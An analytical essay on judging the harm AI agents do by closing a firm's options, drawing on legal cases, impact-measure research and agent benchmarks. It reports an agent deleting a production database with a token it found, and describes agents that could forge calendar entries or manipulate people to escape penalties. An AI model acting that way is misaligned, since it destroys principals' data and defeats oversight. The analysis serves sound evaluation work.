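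The defender can also consider the bombing and the planned attack together. If neither had threatened the camp, the refugees would have lived, so the two together left them much worse off, even if neither did so alone. This counts the harm that the separate comparisons miss, but it doesn't show how to divide that harm between the drone and the rebels, given that the drone did all the killing.

Richens and colleagues base their measure on the comparative account, and they think a causal analysis can resolve such cases without giving it up. For complicated cases, they measure harm along particular causal paths, such as the path from the bombing to the deaths that doesn't run through the rebels. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose the paths, so whoever builds the model has too much freedom to shape the result.

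Causal accounts have difficulties too. Beckers and colleagues discuss objections from the philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg. One objection uses a case with essentially the same structure as that of the autonomous car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash. Under the Halpern-Pearl test, the judge can hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary vehicle ahead. With that fact fixed, the driver, Bob, would have been unhurt if the car had not swerved. The swerve therefore counts as causing his injury, although without it he would have been in the worse crash and hurt much more badly.

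Carlson, Johansson and Risberg think there is no harm in such a case. Beckers and colleagues say there is harm but not *strict harm*, a term they reserve for cases where the alternative would not have been worse. The manufacturer can then argue that causing the injury was justified.

An agent would be in the manufacturer's position if it took a database offline for an hour because a fault was about to destroy the database. By the causal test, the agent caused the outage, which is true and should be recorded. But a judge who also used that test to measure the loss would blame the agent for losing an hour of access that the firm would not have had anyway.

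Ben Bradley, a critic of the comparative account, concluded from problems like preemption that philosophers should replace the notion of harm with clearer ones. A judge of AI agents can follow that advice by reporting separately which event closed the option and how much worse off the firm was as a result. The Halpern-Pearl test is better suited to identifying the event, and a comparison in option-days is better suited to measuring the loss.

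### The boy on the bridge

*Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co.* (New Hampshire Supreme Court, 1932), a real case of preemption, shows why the two findings should stay separate. A 14-year-old boy sitting on a high bridge girder lost his balance and grabbed an electric wire to save himself. The wire normally carried no current in the daytime, but it did at that moment, and it electrocuted him.

The power company asked for a verdict in its favour, arguing that it owed no duty to a boy who had no right to climb there. The court refused. Boys had been climbing the girders for years, the company's foreman had once complained to the city marshal about them, and there was evidence that the company could have rerouted the wires or insulated them better. A jury could therefore find that the company had been careless.

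In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co.*, the company's electric current killed a boy who was already falling. According to the Casebriefs summary, a jury must decide whether damages are available when the victim would have died or suffered serious injury anyway. If the fall would have killed him, the shock deprived him of only a moment of life, too short for damages. If he would have survived with serious injuries, the company deprived him of the life he would have had with those injuries. The current killed him in either case, and the jury has to estimate how much life he had left.

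*Dillon* differs from *The Golden Victory* in when the other threat appeared. The boy had lost his balance before he touched the wire, so even someone judging by foresight would have put a low value on his remaining life. When the charterers handed back the ship, the war was still uncertain, so only someone judging by hindsight could cut off the damages completely. For an agent, a deletion that was already scheduled is like the fall, and a failure that nobody expected is more like the war.

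### Two agents after the same snapshot

Preemption is harder to handle when the backup cause is another agent. Suppose a firm has two agents clearing disk space, and Agent A deletes a snapshot that the firm wanted to keep. Agent B had the same snapshot on its own list and would have deleted it five minutes later.

If either A or B alone had been idle on Friday, the other would still have deleted the snapshot. The inaction baseline, applied to each agent in turn, therefore attributes the loss to neither, even though the snapshot is gone. Counting option-days barely helps, because it attributes only five minutes of loss to A. Replacing A with a competent delegate doesn't help either, since B would still delete the snapshot that the delegate had kept.

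The Halpern-Pearl test picks out A. If B's not deleting the snapshot is kept fixed, the snapshot survives without A's command. The results change with the timing and with the number of copies:

| What happened | But-for test | Halpern-Pearl test |
|---|---|---|
| A deletes the only copy; B would have done so five minutes later | Neither caused the loss | A caused it |
| A and B delete the only copy at the same instant | Neither caused the loss | Each is part of the cause |
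| A deletes one of two copies, and B deletes the other | Each caused the loss | Each caused it |

In the second row, removing either agent's command leaves the other's in place, so neither command passes the test alone. Removing both saves the snapshot, so the two commands together are the cause, and the definition counts each as part of it.

To measure the loss, the judge should compare the actual outcome with the outcome if both agents had been idle. The firm would then still have the snapshot, so it has lost all the days it would have kept it. The judge can then use the causal test to find which agent's command accounts for that loss. If the baseline is a competent delegate, the judge should likewise replace both agents with competent people.

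If an option would have expired even without any agents, as when a supplier's website is about to close, it is fair to hold an agent responsible only for the time it cut off. But B's plan to delete the snapshot was part of what the firm's agents were doing. If that plan excused A, adding a second careless agent could leave the firm less protected, because each agent's actions would excuse the other's. The risk is greatest when both agents run the same software and so tend to make the same mistakes.

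B didn't cause the loss, but the firm still has reason to correct B. Its list shows that it would have deleted a snapshot the firm wanted, and next time A may not act first.

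## Options the principal was about to close

The firm itself may have already planned to close an option that the agent closed. In the storage example, the agent shut down the old server on Tuesday, two days before its owner was due to do so. The owner could have called off the shutdown at any time before Thursday. This differs from cancelling access to a supplier's website shortly before the supplier switches it off, because the firm could not have kept the website open past that deadline.

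### The freedom to change one's mind

An agent that carries out a principal's plan early takes away the last few days of use and the chance to drop the plan. That chance is valuable because people learn things between deciding and acting.

Suppose the server's owner had planned to email everyone on Wednesday to warn them of the shutdown. There was a 10% chance that the accounts team would reply that their year-end reports still ran on the server. He would then have kept it, which would have been worth £500 to the firm. On Tuesday, the option to call off the shutdown was therefore worth £50 on average. If ordinary use was worth £5 a day, the early shutdown cost the firm £60, with £10 for the two days of lost use and £50 for the lost option.

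A judge can include the £50 by assuming in the baseline that the server had a 10% chance of still running on Friday, or by valuing Tuesday and Wednesday more highly because the owner could still change his mind. Doing both would count the same loss twice.

In the loss formula, reachability measures what the firm *could* bring about. On Tuesday the option "keep the server for another year" has a reachability of 1 in the baseline, even if the owner is sure he doesn't want it. By Friday its reachability is 0, because the baseline now includes the shutdown. The owner's wishes are the same on both days, so the formula has to account for them through the option's weight.

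Hindsight also helps less here than it did with the supplier's offer. Once the agent has shut down the server, the owner has no reason to send his email, so nobody learns what the replies would have been. If the accounts team complains when the server disappears, that is good evidence that they would have objected beforehand. But they may not notice until December, in which case a judge reviewing the job on Friday can only estimate whether they would have objected.

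### Four kinds of closure

Unlike a scheduled change, which takes effect unless somebody stops it, an intended change happens only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a manager tells colleagues on Monday that she will probably cancel a translation service by Friday. The agent reads her message and cancels the service on Tuesday, and the provider no longer offers the old terms. Keeping the service was worth 100 to the firm, and there was a 70% chance that the manager would have cancelled it herself.

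Sometimes the principal closes the option because of something the agent reported. Suppose the agent tells the manager that nobody has opened a photo library since March. The agent had checked only one of the two access logs, and the design team uses the library every week. The manager believes the report and deletes the library on Wednesday.

An agent can also preserve an option that the principal wanted to close. Suppose the firm's rules require it to destroy job applications after six months, and an automatic process will delete a batch on Wednesday. The agent copies the files to another drive beforehand as a precaution.

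The table shows what a judge would find on Friday, assuming that the server's owner would have gone ahead with the shutdown.

| Baseline | Server shut down early | Service the manager would probably have cancelled | Library deleted after a false report | Applications kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Loss | Loss of 100 | Loss | No loss |
| Inaction (idle) | No loss by Friday | Loss of 30 | Loss | No loss |
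| Inaction (never deployed) | No loss by Friday | Loss of 30, or less if she would have had to cut the bill herself | Loss, unless she would have made the same mistake without the agent | No loss |
| Stepwise inaction, projected to Friday | No loss | Loss of 30 | Loss, charged to the report | No loss |
| Competent delegate | No loss by Friday | Loss of 30, if asking her wouldn't have changed her mind | Loss, because a careful person would have checked both logs | No loss |

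If the judge compares only the states right after each action, the stepwise baseline gives a loss of 100 for the service and none for the library. The report itself closed no options, and the agent did not carry out the deletion.

The last column is misleading because the firm wanted the files gone, but the formula counts no loss while the option "read the old applications" is still open. A judge can correct this by adding the option "have no copies left after Wednesday", which the firm could have ensured on Monday but can't by Friday. All four baselines then show a loss. If the firm had instead told the agent to destroy the files and the agent hadn't done it, the idle version of inaction and the stepwise baseline would miss the loss, as they do with the lapsed quote.

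Wording the option this way also matters for training. An agent penalised for every option lost since Monday has a reason to rescue files from the shredder, just as the agent in the sushi experiment had a reason to take the dish.

#### Predicting the principal

Both versions of inaction need a model of the principal, because the judge has to project the world forward and the principal is part of it. This was easy in the toy restaurant, where the person always eats the dish if it arrives. In a firm, the judge has to predict what the manager would have done about the translation service.

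The prediction differs between the two versions. If nobody had deployed the agent, the manager would have known on Monday that she had to cut the bill herself, so she might have been more likely to cancel. If the agent had sat idle, she might have waited for it until Thursday and then cancelled several services in a hurry.

The competent-delegate baseline has the same problem, because a careful delegate would have asked the manager before cancelling anything, and the judge would have to predict her answer. Only the starting-state baseline and a stepwise comparison limited to the next moment need no prediction, but they give a loss of 100 for a service she would probably have cancelled within days.

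### Clinginess

The manager deleted the photo library because of the agent's false report, so it seems right to hold the agent responsible. But suppose the report had been true and nobody had used the library since March. Without the report, the manager would still have kept the library, so the inaction baseline attributes this deletion to the agent too.

In his early work on impact measures, Turner called an agent *clingy* if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops other people from causing them. An agent has a reason to be clingy if its penalty covers what people do in response to it. One reader gave the example of an AI that finds a cure for cancer but keeps it secret because telling anyone would have the side effect of curing people, and Turner agreed that this might happen. Similarly, an agent could avoid a penalty by not mentioning that a photo library is unused.

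His proposed solution was to hold the other party's policy fixed in the counterfactual. Let *H* be a human, *M* a machine, and π<sub>H</sub> and π<sub>M</sub> their policies. The simple comparison penalises

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M)-\text{effects}(\pi_H,\varnothing)$$

that is, the effects that occur when *M* carries out its policy but not when it does nothing. In the world where *M* does nothing, *H* has nothing to react to and may behave differently, and *M* pays for the difference. Turner's version has *H* behave in both worlds as if *M* had acted:

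$$\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M)-\text{effects}(\pi_{H\mid\pi_M},\varnothing)$$

If *H* would break a vase after seeing what *M* did, *H* now breaks it in both worlds, so *M* pays nothing for it.

This works only if *H* can do the same things in both worlds. Suppose *M* pushes a vase to the left, and *H* can break it only in its new position. If *H* breaks it, *M* is again penalised for *H*'s decision. Turner therefore made the comparison turn by turn. At each turn, *M* simulates both acting and not acting, and lists the effects that occur only if it acts. It is penalised only for those that also occur, at the same moment, when it carries out the whole plan. Otherwise a machine that pushed a vase off a table and caught it would be penalised for a broken vase. The scheme assumes that *M* can predict perfectly how people will react and what will follow.

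#### Getting other people to do the damage

Turner saw the main weakness himself. If *M* is not penalised for what *H* does, it can threaten or manipulate *H* into doing the damage. He thought this might be a basic trade-off. A machine penalised for everyone's reactions has a reason to restrict people's freedom, but excusing those reactions is safe only if the machine would never exploit the exemption. He doubted that anyone could separate ordinary influence from manipulation without difficult value judgements.

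A reader agreed about manipulation but questioned the other half of the trade-off. Stopping people from acting is a large effect, so a machine penalized for people's reactions might just avoid influencing them unduly. The reader saw a different trade-off, in which comparing with inaction from the start discourages manipulation but can lead to offsetting, while comparing step by step does the opposite.

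The same reader later objected that delayed effects would escape the penalty, as they do in any one-step comparison. Turner replied that each simulation works like an inaction rollout with no end date. That answers the objection only if the machine can predict as well as the scheme assumes.

Holding the manager's policy fixed gives the wrong verdict on the photo library. She deletes it in both worlds, so the agent isn't blamed for its false report, and wouldn't be even if it had lied deliberately. A judge can avoid this by correcting the report in the baseline instead of removing it. The manager would almost certainly have kept the library if she had known that designers used it every week, so the loss counts against the agent. If the report was true and complete, there is nothing to correct, and the deletion was her own decision.

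### What a client would have done with good advice

English courts ask the same question when a solicitor has given bad advice. The leading case is *Allied Maples Group Ltd v Simmons & Simmons (a firm)* (1995), from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales.

In 1989 the retailer Allied Maples bought 48 shops from the Gillow group for £26 million. Four of them belonged to a company, Kingsbury, and were hard to transfer, so Allied Maples bought Kingsbury itself. Kingsbury was still liable on leases it had passed on to other tenants. A clause in the draft contract would have protected Allied Maples, but Gillow's solicitors struck it out, and Allied Maples's solicitors didn't warn their client of the risk. Three of those tenants later defaulted, which cost Allied Maples a great deal.

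To know whether the missing warning caused the loss, the court had to consider whether Allied Maples would have gone back to Gillow to ask for protection, and whether Gillow would have agreed. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith treated these questions differently:

- A claimant must prove its own conduct on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it was more likely than not. If it succeeds, the court treats that conduct as certain and makes no deduction for doubt.
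- For a third party's conduct, the claimant need only show a real or substantial chance, which may be below 50%. The court then reduces the damages to match the size of that chance.

The UK Supreme Court confirmed both rules in *Perry (Respondent) v Raleys Solicitors (Appellant)* (2019). Mr Perry, a retired miner, had a hand condition caused by vibrating tools, and he settled his compensation claim for £11,600. He later sued his solicitors, who had not properly advised him that he could also claim for help with household tasks such as gardening and decorating. The trial judge found that his hands didn't significantly limit him in any of those tasks, so he could not have made an honest claim. The Court of Appeal awarded him £14,556 for the lost chance, but the Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision, so he got nothing.

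Thomson (2019), in *Case Comment*, explains why the courts treat the claimant, who is the client, differently from a third party. Both sides should have a full trial about what the client would have done, even where a similar trial of a third party's conduct would be inappropriate. In practice, the client can also usually give evidence, whereas the third party may be unavailable. In two of the cases Stuart-Smith discussed, the person whose choice mattered had died.

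Because the claim must be honest, the court presumes that the client would have claimed only what he honestly could, whatever the real client might have done. Someone judging an AI agent could similarly refuse to count the loss of job applications that the firm says it would have kept, if the firm's own rules required it to destroy them.

### Zero or thirty

There was a 70% chance that the manager would have cancelled the translation service anyway and a 30% chance that she would have kept it. Under the rule for a claimant's own conduct, 30% is not enough, so the loss is 0. If instead the provider had been 70% likely to withdraw the service, the rule for third parties would give a loss of 30 on an option worth 100. The table compares the two rules for an option of that value.

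| Chance that the option would have been closed anyway | Loss if the principal would have closed it | Loss if a third party would have closed it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 80 |
| 49% | 100 | 51 |
| 51% | 0 | 49 |
| 70% | 0 | 30 |

The jump from 100 to 0 is hard to defend. Stuart-Smith quotes Lord Reid, who in *Davies v Taylor* saw little difference between a probability of 51% and one of 49%. A woman had left her husband shortly before he died, and her claim depended on whether they would have got back together. Although that depended partly on what she herself would have done, Lord Reid valued it as a chance, because nobody can prove a future event in the way they can prove a past one. The same seems true of a decision the manager never got round to making.

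But the all-or-nothing rule can be more accurate in a single case. If the manager had a 70% chance of cancelling, a verdict of 0 is right 70% of the time, and its average error is 30. A verdict of 30 is never right, because the true loss is either 0 or 100, and its average error is 42. Over 100 such cases, valuing the chance is more accurate. About 30 managers would have kept the service, so the true loss is about 3,000. Valuing the chance gives that total, while the all-or-nothing rule gives 0. A firm comparing agents over many jobs should therefore value the chance. For a single loss, a judge can give the percentage and say which outcome was more likely.

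When a loss depends on what both parties would have done, an English court applies a different rule to each. Suppose a quote is worth 100, the firm had a 60% chance of requesting an extension, and the supplier had a 50% chance of granting one. Multiplying the probabilities gives a loss of 30. A court would treat the firm's request as certain, because it was more likely than not, and discount only for the supplier's chance of refusing, so it would award 50. If the firm's chance had been 40%, the court would award nothing, though multiplying gives 20.

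Claimants can't choose whichever rule suits them. According to a note from barristers at Hailsham Chambers, the company AssetCo tried to prove on the balance of probabilities what third parties would have done, so that it could recover its loss in full. The trial judge refused to allow this.

#### When the agent destroys something

The all-or-nothing rule less clearly applies to the translation service. Stuart-Smith stated the rule for omissions, such as a solicitor's failure to give advice. For harm caused by a positive act, such as careless driving, he treated the cause as a question of historical fact and assessed the uncertain consequences by their chances. New Law Journal's *Damages* (2010), a digest of *Parabola v Browallia*, likewise reports that a court quantifying a hypothetical loss should evaluate the chances as best it can, unless they are remote speculation. A court might therefore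 find as a fact that the agent ended the service, but award 30 because the manager would probably not have kept it.

The cancellation also saved the firm money. Suppose the 100 was the value of the service before a fee of 40. If the judge deducts the fee first and then applies the 30% chance, the loss is 18. Applying the chance first gives 30, and deducting the fee then gives a loss of −10, which makes the cancellation look like a gain for the firm.

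The Court of Appeal faced this choice in a dispute over a delayed redevelopment in London, described in Hailsham Chambers' *Barrowfen Properties Ltd v. Patel* (2025). The delay cost the owner rent but led to a scheme that was about £2.5 million more profitable. The court deducted that gain before applying the chances that the earlier scheme would have gone ahead. Deducting the gain first also makes sense for the translation service, because the manager would probably have saved the fee without the agent's help.

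### Plans, habits and later statements

A figure such as 70% has to come from evidence of what the principal would have done. A plan recorded before the loss is usually the best evidence, because its writer had no reason to slant it. How much it proves depends on how often the firm carries out such plans. If the firm scheduled 20 server shutdowns last year and 14 happened on schedule, a schedule alone supports a figure of about 70%. A calendar entry that still needs approval supports a lower figure.

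Courts have disagreed about whether to reduce damages because someone might have changed his mind. In *Hall v Meyrick*, a solicitor failed to warn a couple that marrying would cancel their wills. After the man died, the trial judge reduced the woman's damages partly because he might have made a new will and later revised it, though the Court of Appeal reversed the decision on other grounds. In *Otter v Church*, the judge reduced damages by about 10% because a man who died before changing the ownership of some property might never have changed it. Stuart-Smith thought that deduction was wrong, because the man's own estate was the claimant and had already proved that he would probably have acted. On his view, this sort of doubt reduces damages only when it concerns someone other than the claimant.

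Habit can be better evidence of what a person would have done than their apparent interest. In *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol & Co* (1962), a steel erector died after his employer failed to give him a safety belt. His widow lost her claim because there was compelling evidence that he wouldn't have worn one. If a firm has deleted every snapshot at 90 days for two years, a judge can be fairly sure that it would have deleted the next one too. The habit is weaker evidence about an unusual snapshot, such as the only copy made before a major migration.

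Statements made after the loss are much weaker evidence. In England a judge can hear the claimant's own account but need not believe it. New South Wales is stricter. Under section 5D(3) of its *Civil Liability Amendment (Personal Responsibility) Act 2002 No 92* (2002), a court deciding what an injured person would have done can't admit anything she said about it after the harm, unless it counts against her. *Plaintiff's retrospective or self-serving statements not to be allowed into evidence*, by the Australian law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley, reports a decision that applied this rule broadly.

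In an email discussion, Michael Jones objected that the rule is one-sided. The court will hear a patient say she would have had an operation even after a proper warning, which defeats her claim, but it won't hear her say she would have refused. She may have no other way to prove that. Madden, who has written about Australian health law, replied that the rule was not as bad as it might first seem. The court can still consider all the other circumstances, but Jones's point remains strong where there is little other evidence.

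A firm that wants compensation has a reason to say it would have kept the translation service. It may sincerely believe this, because people often notice what something was for only after they have lost it. But a statement against the firm's interest isn't reliable either. If the manager gave the agent too much access, she may want the loss to look small and so say she was about to cancel the service. She may also say this to avoid falling out with the vendor.

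Even someone with nothing at stake may not know what they would have done. Stuart-Smith doubted that evidence from Gillow would help much, since Gillow might well say it couldn't answer a hypothetical question about a negotiation that never took place. A reviewer who reaches the manager before she learns the service is gone can ask whether she still plans to cancel it, which is a simpler question. Her answer is nearly as good as a plan made before the loss.

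## How the comparison is reconstructed from records

A reviewer who reaches the manager in time gets one useful piece of evidence. The other evidence has to come from records, and each baseline requires different records.

| Baseline | Records the judge needs | What the judge does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A snapshot of the firm's systems at handover, plus offers and deadlines held elsewhere | Compares it with the present |
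| Inaction | The same snapshot, and a dated record of everything that other people and processes did | Replays the job with the agent idle |
| Stepwise inaction | The state of the systems just before each action | Replays from each action onwards |
| Competent delegate | The instruction, the access rights and the files as they stood at handover | Gives the task to people who don't know how it ended |

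Small gaps in these records can decide a verdict. In the storage example, the agent isn't responsible for the server being gone by Friday if the server's owner had already scheduled its shutdown for Thursday. A calendar can establish this only if it keeps a version history, because the current entry doesn't show when he scheduled the shutdown.

For the stepwise baseline, the judge needs only one snapshot and a complete log of the changes that followed. Applying the changes in order rebuilds the state at any later moment, so the judge doesn't need a separate snapshot for each of the thousands of actions an agent may take in a week. Changes made in somebody else's system, such as a supplier's website, will usually be missing from the log.

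### Replaying the week without the agent

To reconstruct the inaction baseline for the storage example, a judge could proceed as follows:

1. Restore Monday's snapshot on an isolated copy of the systems that can't send mail or make payments.
2. Set the clock to Monday, so that expiry dates and retention rules take effect on the right days.
3. Feed in the week's other events in order, such as colleagues' edits and incoming mail, but leave out everything the agent did.
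4. Check on the simulated Friday which of the listed options are open.

The third step is the hardest because some of those events were responses to the agent. Suppose other people made 300 changes during the week, 12 of them in response to something the agent had done. A coworker who moved her files after seeing the agent delete old ones, for example, would have had no reason to move them without the agent. The judge can run the replay once with those 12 changes and once without them. If the snapshot still exists at the end of both replays, the judge probably doesn't need to work out what each person would have done.

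This replay doesn't run the agent's language model, because the agent does nothing in it. The same is true of the stepwise baseline.

### When the replay has to run a model again

Some comparisons require running the model, such as when a judge wants to correct one step and let the agent continue, or when another agent at the firm reacted to the first agent. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions.

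The benchmark *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the variation can be. With nothing going wrong in the environment, agents completed one of its tasks, changing the structure of a database, in 48 of 80 runs. The runs combined two models, two agent frameworks and 20 random seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random choices. If the seed had made no difference, each combination of model and framework would have succeeded in all 20 of its runs or in none, and the total would have been a multiple of 20. At least one combination therefore succeeded with some seeds and failed with others.

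One replay is thus only one draw from a distribution. If the snapshot survives in 14 of 20 replays, the best estimate of its reachability in the baseline is 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.48 to 0.86. If it survives in 280 of 400, the interval narrows to about 0.65 to 0.74. Extra replays don't help if the vendor has changed the model since the job, because they come from a different agent.

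#### Pairing the two sets of runs

Even unlimited replays of the agent and of the alternative may not show how often the agent left the firm worse off, just as recovery rates alone couldn't show how many patients a treatment had harmed. Results vary by chance in both sets of runs, and the answer depends on which of the agent's results would have been paired with which of the alternative's in the same week.

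Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this problem for medical treatments. Under their standard statistical assumptions, the share of cases in which an action does worse than a reference action is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{ref}}-\mu_{\text{agent}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{agent}}^2+\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{agent}}\sigma_{\text{ref}}}}\right)$$

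where μ is the average outcome, σ the standard deviation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation ρ is high if the conditions that favour one action also favour the other.

Suppose an agent leaves 70 of a firm's options open on average and a competent delegate leaves 68, each with a standard deviation of 4. Let ρ be the correlation between their results in the same week. If ρ is 0, the agent does worse than the delegate in 36% of weeks. If ρ is 0.9, it does worse in 13%. ρ can't be estimated from separate runs, so the researchers recommend trying a range of values and checking whether the conclusion changes.

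Sah and colleagues run both versions with the same seed, which matches any chance events the test controls but not those of a real week, such as whether a colleague was ill.

### People who can't be replayed

A judge can use the supplier's past behaviour to estimate whether it would have granted an extension on Tuesday, since the judge can't go back and ask. If the supplier has extended 9 of the last 12 quotes when customers asked, the chance of an extension is about 75%, unless something was unusual about this quote. A language model could also play the supplier in a simulation, but its reply would be weak evidence of what the real supplier would have done.

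For the competent-delegate baseline, people can do the actual task on a copy of Monday's files. This is more reliable than asking them what they would have done, because they may skip a check they believe they would make. It also shows how much they differ from one another.

People's judgments can differ widely. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) had two people independently compare each of 130 pairs of plans for repairing damage that an agent had done. Their agreement on which plan was better was only 0.15, where 0 is chance. Competent administrators may agree much more on whether to delete an unlabelled snapshot than these people did on how to repair damage, but a judge who consults only one expert can't tell whether they do.

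### What the agent could have known

A replay shows which options would have survived, but not whether the agent was careless. Suppose the agent deletes a database snapshot on Monday after checking that a second copy exists, and a disk failure destroys the second copy on Thursday. On Friday the judge knows that the firm could have restored the database from the deleted snapshot, but the agent could not have known on Monday that the second copy would be lost.

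Anyone judging whether the agent was at fault should consider only what it had read or could have looked up before it acted, and use later facts only to measure the loss.

People find this separation difficult. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, and their results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good. In the gambles, they also rated it as better when the option not chosen turned out badly. Yet the students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings.

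The gambling result is especially relevant to anyone using baselines, because the counterfactual is the option not chosen. A judge who has just watched a replay in which the firm keeps everything may think worse of the agent's decision than the evidence available on Monday justifies. Professional reviewers may respond differently from students rating short descriptions, but a simple precaution is to have one person assess the decision from a file that ends just before the action while someone else measures the loss.

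### How to game a baseline

If any choice in the comparison is still open after a loss, the vendor or the firm can argue for the option that favours it. The vendor would like to compare its agent with a clumsy delegate, and the firm with an exceptional one.

The agent can also alter the evidence. For example, an agent with write access to the server owner's calendar might add a shutdown for Thursday, then shut the server down on Tuesday. A judge who trusts the calendar will conclude that the firm was about to lose the server anyway. The agent may not have meant to deceive anyone, since it may only have been recording its own plan. The judge should use copies that the agent can't edit, and check who made each entry and when.

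#### A safe default for each action

In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes a more thorough remedy, fixing the counterfactual by contract before the agent starts. Chen, a risk-management researcher at National Chengchi University, wants insurers to price each action that has outside effects before the agent takes it. The contract pairs each such action with a *safe default*, the least committing action that serves the same intent.

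| What the agent intends to do | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Send an email | Save a draft |
| Pay an invoice | Draft the payment for approval |
| Execute a trade | Make a simulated trade |
| Drop a database table | Log the proposed change without making it |

The charge for action *a* is the difference in risk between taking it and taking its default *a*<sup>0</sup>:

$$c_t(a)=\rho_t\bigl(L^{\mathrm{do}(a),\pi^+}\bigr)-\rho_t\bigl(L^{\mathrm{do}(a^0),\pi^+}\bigr)$$

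In this formula, *L* is the eventual loss, π<sup>+</sup> is a fixed assumption about how the agent continues afterwards, and ρ is a measure of risk, which can give extra weight to very bad outcomes. An action that reduces risk is neither penalized nor rewarded. Estimates of *L* can come from a simulator, a causal model or records of earlier runs.

The operator, whoever runs the agent, can't choose the default after seeing the charge. Otherwise it could pick one almost as risky as the action itself, and the difference would be close to zero.

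In the storage example, the default for deleting the snapshot would be to log the proposed deletion. With similar defaults for the other actions, the results match those of the stepwise baseline with a projection to Friday. The safe default mainly replaces the vague "doing nothing" with a named action that both sides have accepted.

A default that is safe for one action may be dangerous for another. If an agent must renew a cloud environment's lease every hour, a default of drafting each renewal for approval could let the lease lapse while everyone is asleep. The contract would need a different default for such maintenance work.

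#### Splitting an action to lower the charge

An operator might also try to break one risky action into many small ones. Chen prevents this by letting the charge depend on a running total within an agreed unit, such as one company's payments in one currency over a rolling period. If *E* is the total so far, Δ the amount that the next action adds, and Φ an agreed function, the charge is

$$\Phi(E+\Delta)-\Phi(E)$$

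As with the stepwise charges earlier, the middle terms cancel in the judge's sum. If Φ(*E*) = *E*², for example, one payment of 10 adds 100 to the sum, and two payments of 5 add 25 and 75, which is also 100.

But if the operator can make the second payment in a new session that starts from zero, each payment counts for only 25. Chen acknowledges this weakness and lists others, such as relabelling an action or sending it through a second agent. The agreed unit has to cover all of these workarounds.

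These charges have a definite value only after the contract has fixed the default, the continuation, the measure of risk, the possible models of the world and the unit for adding up. Chen doesn't claim that they are the only correct charges. This is a single-author working paper with proof sketches, and it leaves the experiments to a companion paper. It shows that such charges can be defined consistently, but not that firms and vendors could agree on them or that operators couldn't avoid them.

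### What current tests measure instead

Most tests of agents avoid these difficulties by asking an easier question. SABench, the set of 201 office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, checks only authorisation. It defines an agent's collateral damage as

$$W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}}\cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

where *W* is the set of changes that the agent made. Besides the changes that the user authorised, the test excuses a few that are routine bookkeeping. No step asks what would have happened otherwise.

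Of 2,211 runs, 15.2% contained at least one unauthorised change. The rate ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across the 11 models, although all completed between 85% and 96% of the tasks. It was highest, at 38.8%, on tasks with an ambiguous instruction, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The test allows no changes on those tasks until the agent has asked for clarification, so an agent that guesses correctly without asking still fails.

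These figures provide little information about lost options. The most common unauthorised actions included replying to emails, commenting on tickets, creating calendar entries and cancelling one occurrence of a meeting. The cancellation fairly clearly removes an option. The other actions mostly add something, though nobody can take back a reply once the recipient has read it. Each model also attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how reliably a model would repeat a particular mistake.

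UndoBench comes closer to a counterfactual. In its main study, a remote service carries out the agent's request but the confirmation never reaches the agent, so an agent that tries again may charge a customer twice. For every run with this fault, Sah and colleagues made a second run with the same seed and no fault.

Agents succeeded in 83.5% of the runs without a fault. In the cases where they had succeeded, they recovered only 46.7% of the time when a fault was introduced. Simply retrying produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of trials. The main study used two small open-weight models, with about 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers report the same gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults in commercial models.

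The comparison removes the fault and leaves the agent in place, so it measures the loss caused by the fault, not the loss the agent caused its principal. It still helps judge lost options, because an option the agent can restore remains partly reachable. SABench can't show this because it doesn't measure whether an agent could repair the damage.

The design of the remote service also made a large difference. On two payment tasks, retrying alone gave the right result in 40% and 65% of cases. When the agent attached a key that let the server recognise a repeated request, both figures rose to 100%. How much an agent's mistake costs can therefore depend on the provider.

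### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, one of its AI agents deleted the live production database that its customers depended on. The founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment separate from production. When some credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It did this with a single command, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database, and the command also deleted the backups. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

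PocketOS resorted to a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

#### Whether the data came back

Press reports disagree on how much data was recovered. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treats the most recent three months of data as permanently lost, while The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* describes a partial restoration with significant gaps. Both are consistent with what Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

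Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion. Leib (2026) reports for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that both Crane and Railway confirmed the recovery. Railway employee Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back. He explains that Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the user interface.

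The recovery is therefore well established, but its completeness is less certain because the main evidence for it is the provider's own statement. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

#### Two options and four baselines

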